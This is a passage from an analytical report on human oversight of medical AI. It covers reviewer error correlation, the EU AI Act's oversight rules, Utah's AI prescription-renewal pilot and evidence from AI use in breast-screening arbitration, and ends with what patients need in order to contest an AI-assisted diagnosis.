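P(both miss) = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + ρ√(d₁(1 − d₁)d₂(1 − d₂))

where d₁ and d₂ are the reviewers' chances of catching an error and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first part of the formula is the chance that both would miss an error if their misses were independent. The second part adds the extra overlap that arises when they tend to miss the same errors. With d = 0.7 for both, they miss 9% at ρ = 0 and 19.5% at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 they miss 30%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

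Reviewers don't have to confer for their misses to be correlated. Suppose that half of the AI's 500 errors look convincing. Two reviewers who have both seen the AI output each catch 40% of the convincing errors and all of the obvious ones, which makes 70% overall. Each misses 60% of the convincing errors, so together they miss 36% of those 250, or 90 errors. Now suppose the second reviewer hasn't seen the AI output and catches 70% of both kinds. The two of them together miss 18% of the convincing errors, which is 45. She is no better at finding errors than before, but she has stopped making the same mistakes as her colleague. (In practice some overlap would remain, because a faint shadow is hard for everyone to see.)

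The hospital must also decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The table is based on reviewers who each catch 70% of errors, wrongly override 2% of correct outputs and spend three minutes on each case. In the column for ρ = 0.5, false overrides have the same correlation. Any third reviewer judges independently.

| Arrangement | AI errors left | Correct outputs overridden | Total wrong at ρ = 0 | Total wrong at ρ = 0.5 | Hours at ρ = 0 |
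|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 150 | 190 | 340 | 340 | 500 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 45 | 376 | 421 | 381 | 1,000 |
| A second reviewer must confirm each rejection | 255 | 4 | 259 | 299 | 527 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 108 | 11 | 119 | 230 | 1,029 |

Letting either reviewer reject an output leaves the fewest AI errors uncaught but nearly doubles the false overrides. With these numbers, two reviewers do twice the work of one and produce more wrong results in total. This may still be the right choice for a deadly disease. The second reviewer prevents 105 missed errors and adds 186 false overrides, so, leaving aside her time, she is worth having if a missed error is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false override. A missed cancer is surely much worse than an unnecessary scan, but the comparison is less clear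 when a false override leads to an unnecessary operation.

Arbitration, which sends disagreements to a third person, does best in the table and adds only 29 hours. But the figures overstate how well it works, because cases that divide two reviewers are likely to be hard for the third as well. Breast screening provides much better evidence on how arbitration works than these calculations do.

Choosing a better reviewer may prevent more errors than adding a second one. If a single reviewer caught 85% of errors and still wrongly overrode 2% of correct outputs, 265 results would be wrong, far fewer than with two average reviewers who can each reject an output. But highly experienced reviewers are scarce. A second reviewer from another profession may be a good compromise, since a pharmacist and a physician are likely to overlook different things.

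Asking the same AI to check its answer is a poor substitute for a second review. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a test in which ten language models were asked "Are you sure?" without being given new clinical information. Their overall diagnostic accuracy fell because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

### Kempt and Nagel's disagreement rule

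Having two people read everything takes a lot of effort. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed using AI for the second opinion on a physician's diagnosis. The physician consults a human colleague only if the AI's diagnosis differs from hers. This saves human effort in routine cases and spares her from having to choose alone between her own judgment and the output of a system that may be unable to explain it.

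In the running example, the reviewer disagrees with the AI in 540 cases. She is right in 350 of them and the AI is right in 190. A colleague would need 27 hours to review only these 540 cases. If the colleague is equally accurate and has the final say, the total number of wrong results falls from 340 to 259 (fourth row of the table), a large improvement for little work. But the number of AI errors left rises from 150 to 255, because the colleague sometimes accepts the AI's recommendation when the first reviewer was right to reject it. Where a missed diagnosis is the main danger, ordering another test would be safer than letting the colleague overrule her.

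The rule does nothing when the physician and the AI agree on a wrong answer. Anna's first radiologist agreed with the software that her X-ray was normal, so nobody would have asked for a second human opinion. The running example has 150 cases like hers, and in each one the agreement will make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Automation bias makes this worse. If seeing the AI output first lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 40%, she agrees with 300 wrong outputs and refers only 390 cases to a colleague. The disagreement rate falls from 5.4% to 3.9%, and a manager might conclude that the software has improved. The rule should therefore require physicians to record their own view before they see the AI's.

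Kempt and Nagel's rule catches only disagreements, but it may still be an improvement because many diagnoses get no second opinion today. A hospital could also ask a colleague to re-read a random 5% of the agreed cases without seeing the earlier answers. That would take about 24 hours and include seven or eight of the 150 hidden errors, enough to show that there is a problem but not to help most of the patients affected.

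A better supplement would be a trigger that doesn't depend on disagreement. Anna's worsening cough, for example, was reason enough to look again. When clinician and system disagree, *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends re-examining the inputs, the evidence and whatever the system left out, then trying another method or seeking a second opinion if the stakes justify it. The same steps make sense when they agree but their answer doesn't fit the patient.

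### Measuring whether reviewers can do the job

These calculations all assume that the reviewer can catch 70% of errors. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They argue that a clinician's involvement provides effective oversight only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge its recommendations and can intervene in practice. A hospital could define a measure for each of these conditions.

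| Condition | What a hospital could measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch, including errors typical of this software | Reviewers catch random mistakes but miss the software's known weaknesses |
| Time | Minutes available per case in the busiest hours, and the catch rate in those hours | The catch rate falls as the queue grows |
| Authority | How many rejections managers reverse without a clinical reason, and how many more steps a rejection takes than an acceptance | Reviewers privately report doubts about outputs they accepted |
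| Ability to intervene | In drills, the share of rejections that stop the report or prescription in time | The reviewer clicks "reject" and the pharmacy fills the order anyway |

Planted errors are the most useful of these measures, since a hospital otherwise rarely knows how many errors its reviewers have missed. Mixing in outputs known to be correct would also show how often reviewers wrongly override correct ones. The tests take up reviewers' time, and staff must make sure that no planted error affects a real patient's care.

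Time is the condition hospitals will be most tempted to cut. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues took ten to twelve minutes per case. At that pace, 10,000 cases would take more than three times the 500 hours in the running example. A hospital that can't spare that much time would do better to review fewer outputs properly than to give every output a few seconds.

To calculate any of these figures, the hospital needs a record of the AI output, the software version, the reviewer's judgment before she saw the output, her final decision and who settled any disagreement. Later results, such as a biopsy, show whether the AI output or the reviewer was correct. If the review form makes reviewers explain every rejection but lets them accept with one click, busy reviewers will accept more often. Asking for a brief reason in a random share of acceptances would make the burden more even.

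### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

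Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers three of van de Sande and colleagues' conditions fairly well. Neither article expressly mentions time, although one could argue that a rushed reviewer lacks the necessary support. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of outputs a hospital should review or whether the reviewer should judge the case before seeing the system's output.

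Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise people in a crowd, but not for medical AI. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. A hospital may still be wise to have two radiologists read each scan.

AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Most software that interprets scans or suggests diagnoses meets this test. The Act also lists a few health uses as high-risk directly, including emergency patient triage.

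Neither group has to comply yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so some hospitals could be using software not covered by Article 14 for years afterwards. The rules for devices may also change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would apply only through device legislation. Until the new duties begin, existing medical device law continues to apply.

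### Utah's plan to reduce review in stages

Full review is hard to sustain, so hospitals and regulators need a way to decide when to relax it. The clearest public example is a pilot in Utah in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

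The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and decides whether a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal is appropriate. It may renew 192 listed drugs, but it may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Complex or conflicting cases go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one too. Physician review then shrinks in three phases:

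- **Phase One:** for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase Two:** for the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- **Phase Three:** physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, gives a different threshold of 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would total 2,250 across the nine classes on the agreement's drug list. The signed text is the better authority, and a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also gives the threshold as 250 patients.

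According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each step, so reaching 250 patients does not automatically end Phase One. The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't specify what result would be safe enough on any of them.

A sample of 250 also can't rule out rare harm. If physicians found no serious error in any of the cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the usual statistical rule is to divide three by the number of cases). After 1,250 cases with no serious error, the limit would be about 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. These limits assume that the physicians would have noticed every serious error.

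About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in Phase One and that the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated disagreements between its physicians and the AI as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone might deliberately exploit, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

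In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the referrals appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published later, still described the pilot as being in its first phase.

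At a 91% agreement rate, physicians would still disagree with about 65 of the 720 renewals the AI would recommend in every 1,000 requests. Some of those disagreements will be differences in preference, and the AI may be right in others. In Phase Three, though, reviewers would see only three to seven of the 65. Pharmacists might stop a few more, and the remaining renewals would go through.

The true level of disagreement could also be higher. The physicians who supplied the data work with Doctronic, and automation bias may have made them too ready to agree with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. That review would be most informative if outside physicians decided a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers.

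Reviewers may also share the AI's blind spots. Utah considered making access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). A physician who can't see a worrying kidney test from last month is likely to approve the same unsafe renewal as the software. Adding a second physician with the same limited information would hardly reduce these correlated misses.

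In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a reasonable justification for Phase One, but not for the later phases. In Phase Two, a patient may take the first tablets before anyone reviews the decision. The state can change or cancel the pilot, but the agreement doesn't set an error rate at which it would go back from reviewing a sample of decisions to reviewing all of them.

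Utah has since extended the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots announced on 5 October 2026, for acne treatment, pelvic floor therapy and another prescription refill service, August AI. Licensed prescribers will check August AI's refills beforehand at first, and afterwards only in later phases. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's list of about 148 drugs is ranked by risk and begins with the safer ones, and that outside evaluators will assess the service. Both changes improve on the Doctronic agreement, under which a blood thinner and a vitamin tablet move to lighter review after the same number of patients.

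## Second readers and arbitration in breast screening

Most breast screening programmes outside the United States already have two people read every mammogram, and many follow the women for years afterwards. These programmes can therefore measure things that most hospitals have to guess, such as how often a reviewer rejects a correct AI finding.

### How ordinary double reading works

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. A reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, looks at four images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A second reader also makes this decision. If neither would recall her, she gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where one or more further readers look at the images, any earlier mammograms and both readers' notes, and make the final decision. When both readers want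 a recall, some centres call the woman back directly and others send the case to arbitration first.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* gives figures from Norway. Out of every 1,000 examinations, 88 went to a consensus discussion (the Norwegian form of arbitration), 32 led to a recall and about 6 led to a cancer diagnosis. Nearly 2 more women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

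The second reading and the arbitration both affect the accuracy of screening. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, first readers alone had a sensitivity of 63.5%, compared with 74.0% for the full process, at almost the same specificity. Among the cases that reached them, arbitrators caught 91.2% of the cancers but cleared only 52.5% of the women without cancer. The calculations in the previous section assumed that a third reviewer does as well on disputed cases as on ordinary ones, but these arbitrators did worse on disputed cases.

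In double reading, the second opinion may also not be fully independent of the first. In four of the five NHS services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

### Three places for the AI

Researchers have tried AI at three points in this process, and who checks whom is different in each.

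| Use of AI | Human readings before arbitration | What the AI checks | Who checks the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the second reader | One | The first reader's decision | Arbitrators, if the AI and the first reader disagree |
| AI adds a read after two humans | Two | The humans' decision not to recall | Senior readers, if the AI would recall |
| AI decides how many humans read the scan | One or two, depending on the AI's risk score | Nothing separately, though it may mark suspicious areas for the readers | The one or two radiologists who read the scan |

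Replacing the second reader with AI saves a lot of work, but if the AI and the first reader both miss a cancer, nobody else checks the scan. Adding AI as an extra reader keeps both human readings, so it can only add recalls, and it takes more time. When AI scores determine how many people read each scan, a scan with a low score gets one reader instead of two, which leaves one fewer person who might notice that the score is wrong.

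### Replacing the second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, *Nature Cancer*, March 2026) is the most detailed test of the first arrangement. The researchers selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres, most of them screened in 2016, and ran Google's mammography software on their images. The software could not handle some examinations, such as those of women with implants, so 45,602 women remained. For each woman, the researchers knew what the two original readers had decided and whether she was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

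They then compared two versions of each woman's screening. The human arm used both original readers' decisions, while the AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the software's. When a case in either arm met the centre's rule for arbitration, two of 22 accredited readers made a new decision. This produced 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. In the AI arm, the pair saw the first reader's opinion and boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas. Since the mammograms were old, no decision affected a patient.

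After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The sensitivities look poor because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which may have been invisible at the original screening. For cancers found at that screening, sensitivity was about 92% in both arms.

The researchers decided beforehand to call the AI arm "noninferior" if they could rule out that it was more than five percentage points worse. It passed easily on sensitivity, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better. The margin was too wide to be of much use for specificity, because a five-point drop would have meant about 2,240 extra false recalls, on top of roughly 1,570 in the human arm. The wide margin did not matter here because the AI arm had slightly fewer false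 recalls. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a smaller one.

Human screen reads fell by 46%, after allowing for the women who would still need two readers because the software could not handle their images. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every recall. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read, the researchers estimate that total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Applying that assumption directly to their published counts gives a reduction of about a third at both centres, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for five services. Kelly and colleagues note that some services use radiographers for screen reads but not for arbitration, so the extra arbitration may fall on the scarcest staff.

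### What arbitration did to the AI's findings

The AI arm looked much better at finding cancers early before arbitration, but most of its lead disappeared afterwards. Before arbitration, at least one of the AI arm's two readers had flagged 32.4% of the women who later had an interval cancer, compared with 15.4% in the human arm. For cancers found at the next screening, the figures were 34.0% and 12.8%. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% in the AI arm and 5.9% in the human arm for interval cancers, and to 8.1% and 5.5% for cancers found at the next screening.

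Estimates that leave out the arbitrators may be unreliable. When Kelly and colleagues used historical data to simulate replacing the second reader, without asking anyone to arbitrate, cancer detection rose by 17.7%. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls. Of the women affected, 13 had a cancer that the original screening found, 28 had an interval cancer and 52 had a cancer found at the next screening. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 wrong recalls, about 25 for every correct one they overruled.

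That trade-off is defensible if a recall is frightening and most of the cancers in the overruled cases were hard to see. However, of the 2,400 women whose AI recall the arbitrators rejected, 93 (3.9%) had cancer or developed it, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. A programme could offer these women another mammogram after one year instead of three. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up for certain groups as one possible use of AI, and these women would be obvious candidates.

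In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google, which developed the system, say the 93 cases show a need to build trust among experts and to explain the AI's results better. More trust alone might not help, because arbitrators who simply accepted more of the AI's recalls would also accept more of the 2,307 wrong ones. They need some way to tell correct recalls from wrong ones, such as a confidence value for each box, which the software did not show them. They also had little practice with AI. Only one of the 22 had used it before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 example cases and a short pilot.

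Some evidence suggests that arbitrators hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold each other. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of nearly 55,000 women, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms, and a consensus panel discussed those that at least one of them had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, panels recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by AI. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist and 22% of those flagged only by AI had cancer.

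A panel that recalls only the most alarming AI flags will find cancer in a high share of them, so the 22% doesn't by itself prove that the panels were biased against the AI. It is better to compare results per flag. Out of 1,000 flags from a single radiologist, the panels recalled 142 women and found about 5 cancers. Out of 1,000 from the AI alone, they recalled 46 and found about 10. The AI's flags led to twice as many cancers found from a third as many recalls, which suggests that the panels were too ready to dismiss the AI, too reluctant to dismiss a colleague, or both. The numbers are small, though. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* counts 263 recalls in the single-radiologist group, so that group's 3.4% represents only about nine cancers.

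### When an override is really wrong

A cancer diagnosed two years later doesn't prove that the arbitrators misjudged the mammogram they saw, so the 93 overruled recalls may not all have been false overrides.

An interval cancer may not have been visible on the earlier screening mammogram, or may not have existed yet. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in 68.9% of them and classed the other 31.1% as potentially missed. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) covers 46 interval cancers, of which radiologists rated 41% as truly negative, 42% as showing only minimal signs, and 17% as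 clear misses. These reviewers knew that cancer had followed, and a faint shadow is much easier to see as suspicious once you know where a tumour grew, so even the lower estimates of missed cancers may be too harsh on the original readers.

The AI may also have correctly flagged a woman for recall without marking her cancer. For 84 of the 93 overruled recalls, Warren and colleagues could compare the areas the AI marked with the location of the cancer. In 36 of them, the AI had not marked the cancer, so an arbitrator who rejected the recall because the marked area looked normal was right about that area. Of the other 48, the AI marked only the cancer in 24, the cancer and other areas in 20, and one of several cancers in 4.

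Some of the AI's hits will be due to chance. It marked at least one area on 7% of the mammograms of women who stayed free of cancer. A program that flagged 7% of women at random would flag about 26 of the 371 women in the study whose cancers appeared later.

Arbitrators sometimes had good grounds for overruling the AI because they could consult earlier mammograms, which the software doesn't analyse. These were available for three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. A patch that has looked the same for three years is usually less worrying than a new one. That rule gave false reassurance in these women, but this doesn't make it a bad rule.

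The clearest false overrides involve the 13 cancers found at the original screening, because readers had recalled those women and tests had confirmed the cancer. Some of the other 80 overrides were probably mistakes too, particularly those where the AI marked only the correct location. To count the mistakes fairly, readers who don't know the outcomes would need to review the mammograms on which the AI was overruled, mixed in with normal ones.

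### Adding an extra read

The GEMINI study tested the second arrangement on real patients in Aberdeen in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women who had ordinary double reading while an AI system called Mia read the same images, with its results hidden from the human readers. If the readers decided not to recall a woman but Mia's result favoured recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her images again with Mia's suspicious areas outlined.

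Mia flagged 1,345 women this way. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, seven of which were invasive. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra read raised detection by about 10%, recalls by 11% and reading work by 6%. In four of the 11 cases, human arbitrators had already reviewed the woman in ordinary arbitration and decided not to recall her.

The senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of the 1,345 extra reviews, recalling 7 of those women and finding 3 cancers. In over half of the cases they dismissed, their reason was that the mammogram showed no notable change from an earlier one. The quick reviews may reflect efficient expert judgment, but the results do not include three years of follow-up, so nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women whose cases they dismissed will turn out to have cancer.

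The study's often-quoted workload saving of up to 31% comes from a simulation, not from the extra read alone. The simulation combines the extra read with using Mia in place of the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader agree not to recall. The figure assumes that one person does each extra review. The saving falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three, and GEMINI used two or three.

Other programmes have found similar gains, but with different numbers of extra recalls. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an extra AI read in Hungary could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, compared with one more in GEMINI. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 German study of 15,356 women, AI alone picked up 10 of the 115 cancers. Consensus discussions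 rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. That is about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with five in GEMINI.

### Letting AI choose one reader or two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which an AI risk score determined how many radiologists would read each scan. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The same paper tested the version of the software used in MASAI on past examinations and found that 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening had scored 10. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9% would have had only one reader. In the trial, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so they did not judge the scans independently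 of it. The Dratsch experiment suggests that this could be risky when the software is wrong.

The final results are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026). The workload figure is from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the detection rates are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

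| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial mainly tested whether reading fewer scans twice would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers had agreed to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target.

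This result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not show that AI reduced them or that the two methods are equally good. The expert panel describes the 12% fall as nonsignificant. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference in absolute terms. For every 100,000 women screened, the data are compatible with anything from 70 fewer interval cancers to 28 more. Someone who thinks 28 more is too many to accept in exchange for a 44% cut in reading could reasonably reject the 20% margin, even though the trial's result fell within it.

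The statistical evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that screening found. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group 93, so the percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but it may also mean treating some women for cancers that would never have harmed them (overdiagnosis).

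The expert panel thinks overdiagnosis is the less likely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is only moderately reassuring, since a cancer that would never have caused harm could look the same. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI mainly brought diagnoses forward.

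MASAI measured interval cancers, not deaths. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", and it is probably the best available without waiting many more years. The trial also tested the AI's marks together with sending most scans to one reader. It can't separate the two effects, so it doesn't show how well a single radiologist catches the software's mistakes.

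### What other fields can borrow

The percentages from these studies will not carry over to other parts of medicine. In screening, readers answer a yes-or-no question about mostly healthy women, and the answer can usually wait a few days. A doctor treating pneumonia chooses among several drugs, doses and places of care, so two reviewers can recommend different plans without either being wrong, and an arbitrator may prefer a third.

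Learning who was right is also much harder in other fields. Even in screening, the two NHS studies had to add interval cancers from other years, because local databases held fewer than the national system reported. An emergency department that sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never learn of the mistake if the patient goes to a different hospital. Treatment adds to the difficulty. If an AI system suggests a virus but the doctor overrules it and prescribes antibiotics, the patient's recovery doesn't show which of them was right.

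Breast screening also had arbitrators before it had AI, and the centre where arbitrations rose by 142% was already running an arbitration service. A hospital ward at night usually has no other doctor available to step in when a colleague disagrees with an AI program's recommendation, so adding AI there could create many disagreements that nobody has time to resolve.

These researchers' methods for testing AI are much easier to borrow. Warren and colleagues measured the results after people had responded to the AI, and these were worse than the software's own accuracy would suggest. A hospital buying a system to read chest X-rays could ask for the same kind of evidence. It could also copy GEMINI and hide the AI's answer until the ordinary readers have finished, so that it can count what the readers and the AI each add.

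A screening service should also expect to adjust the AI system. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that recall rates depend more on the chosen threshold and on arbitration than on the algorithm. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at 12 London sites, using a threshold set on mammograms from 2016. On new patients, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers noticed within about two weeks and raised the threshold. Had the system been live, the arbitrators would have had to handle the extra cases.

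## How patients can contest a diagnosis or treatment recommendation

Hospitals and screening services decide when to run the checks described so far, but a patient who doubts a result has to start a review herself. If the result came from an AI recommendation, she needs to find out that AI was involved, get enough information to say what might be wrong, reach someone who can reconsider the result, and receive either an answer or another way to get care.

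Daniel, an invented patient, is 44 and has a dark mole on his calf. His family doctor photographs it and sends the picture to a hospital, where software rates the mole benign. A dermatologist approves the rating without examining him. It is one of forty she approves that morning. Daniel gets a letter saying he needs no treatment. The mole has grown over the summer, but the referral form had no question about growth.

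### Finding out that AI was involved

Daniel's letter carries the dermatologist's name and doesn't mention software, so he has no reason to ask about it. The hospital may not have broken any rule. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds it unclear whether doctors in EU countries must disclose AI at every step as part of their general duty to inform patients. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* notes that the amendments agreed in May 2026 set fixed start dates for this duty. But the duty covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which leaves out most diagnostic software.

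Some American states go further. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, to tell their patients. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, is narrower. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. Providers can leave both out if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. This exception lets a clinician's review replace telling the patient, which is hard to justify if the clinician only glanced at the message. Neither law gives patients a right to have anyone reconsider a diagnosis.

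Telling Daniel only that "we use AI" would not help him much either. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should know where AI enters their care, what decisions it can influence and which ones remain under human control. A useful letter would tell Daniel that software rated his photograph benign and that a dermatologist approved the rating without seeing him. This would be easy for the hospital to add, and Daniel could then ask whether a dermatologist should examine him in person.

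### Thirteen things a patient might need to know

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) set out what a patient needs after learning that AI was involved. They start from the right to contest automated decisions in European data protection law and argue that a bare right to contest is "empty". Without an explanation good enough to support an objection, Daniel could tell the hospital that he disagrees but not why, and the hospital could simply repeat its answer.

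Ploug and Holm base the contents of the explanation on the interests that patients have a right to protect. Daniel's interests in privacy and safety give him a reason to contest the use of his data, which may be sensitive, out of date or wrong. His interest in avoiding discrimination gives him a reason to contest bias. Safety is also a reason to contest the software's performance and how work is divided between software and staff, since a poor division can encourage automation bias. The table lists their thirteen items under these four headings, with invented answers for Daniel's case.

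| Head | Item | What the hospital might tell Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. Types of data | One photograph, his age and the position of the mole |
| | 2. Sources of data | The family doctor's camera and referral form |
| Bias | 3. Training data | 60,000 photographs, mostly of light-skinned patients |
| | 4. Who labelled the training data | Dermatologists at three hospitals |
| | 5. Tests for bias | By age and sex, but not by skin colour |
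| Performance | 6. Accuracy | It flags 90% of melanomas and clears 80% of harmless moles |
| | 7. How anyone measured the accuracy | On stored photographs, checked against biopsies |
| | 8. Key indicators | Even colour and a regular border |
| | 9. Alternatives | Melanoma, with a probability of 2% |
| | 10. What would lead to reconsideration | Growth, bleeding or a change of colour |
| Division of labour | 11. The AI's part | It rated the photograph before anyone at the hospital saw it |
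| | 12. The clinicians' part | A dermatologist approved the rating without examining him |
| | 13. Who is responsible | The hospital |

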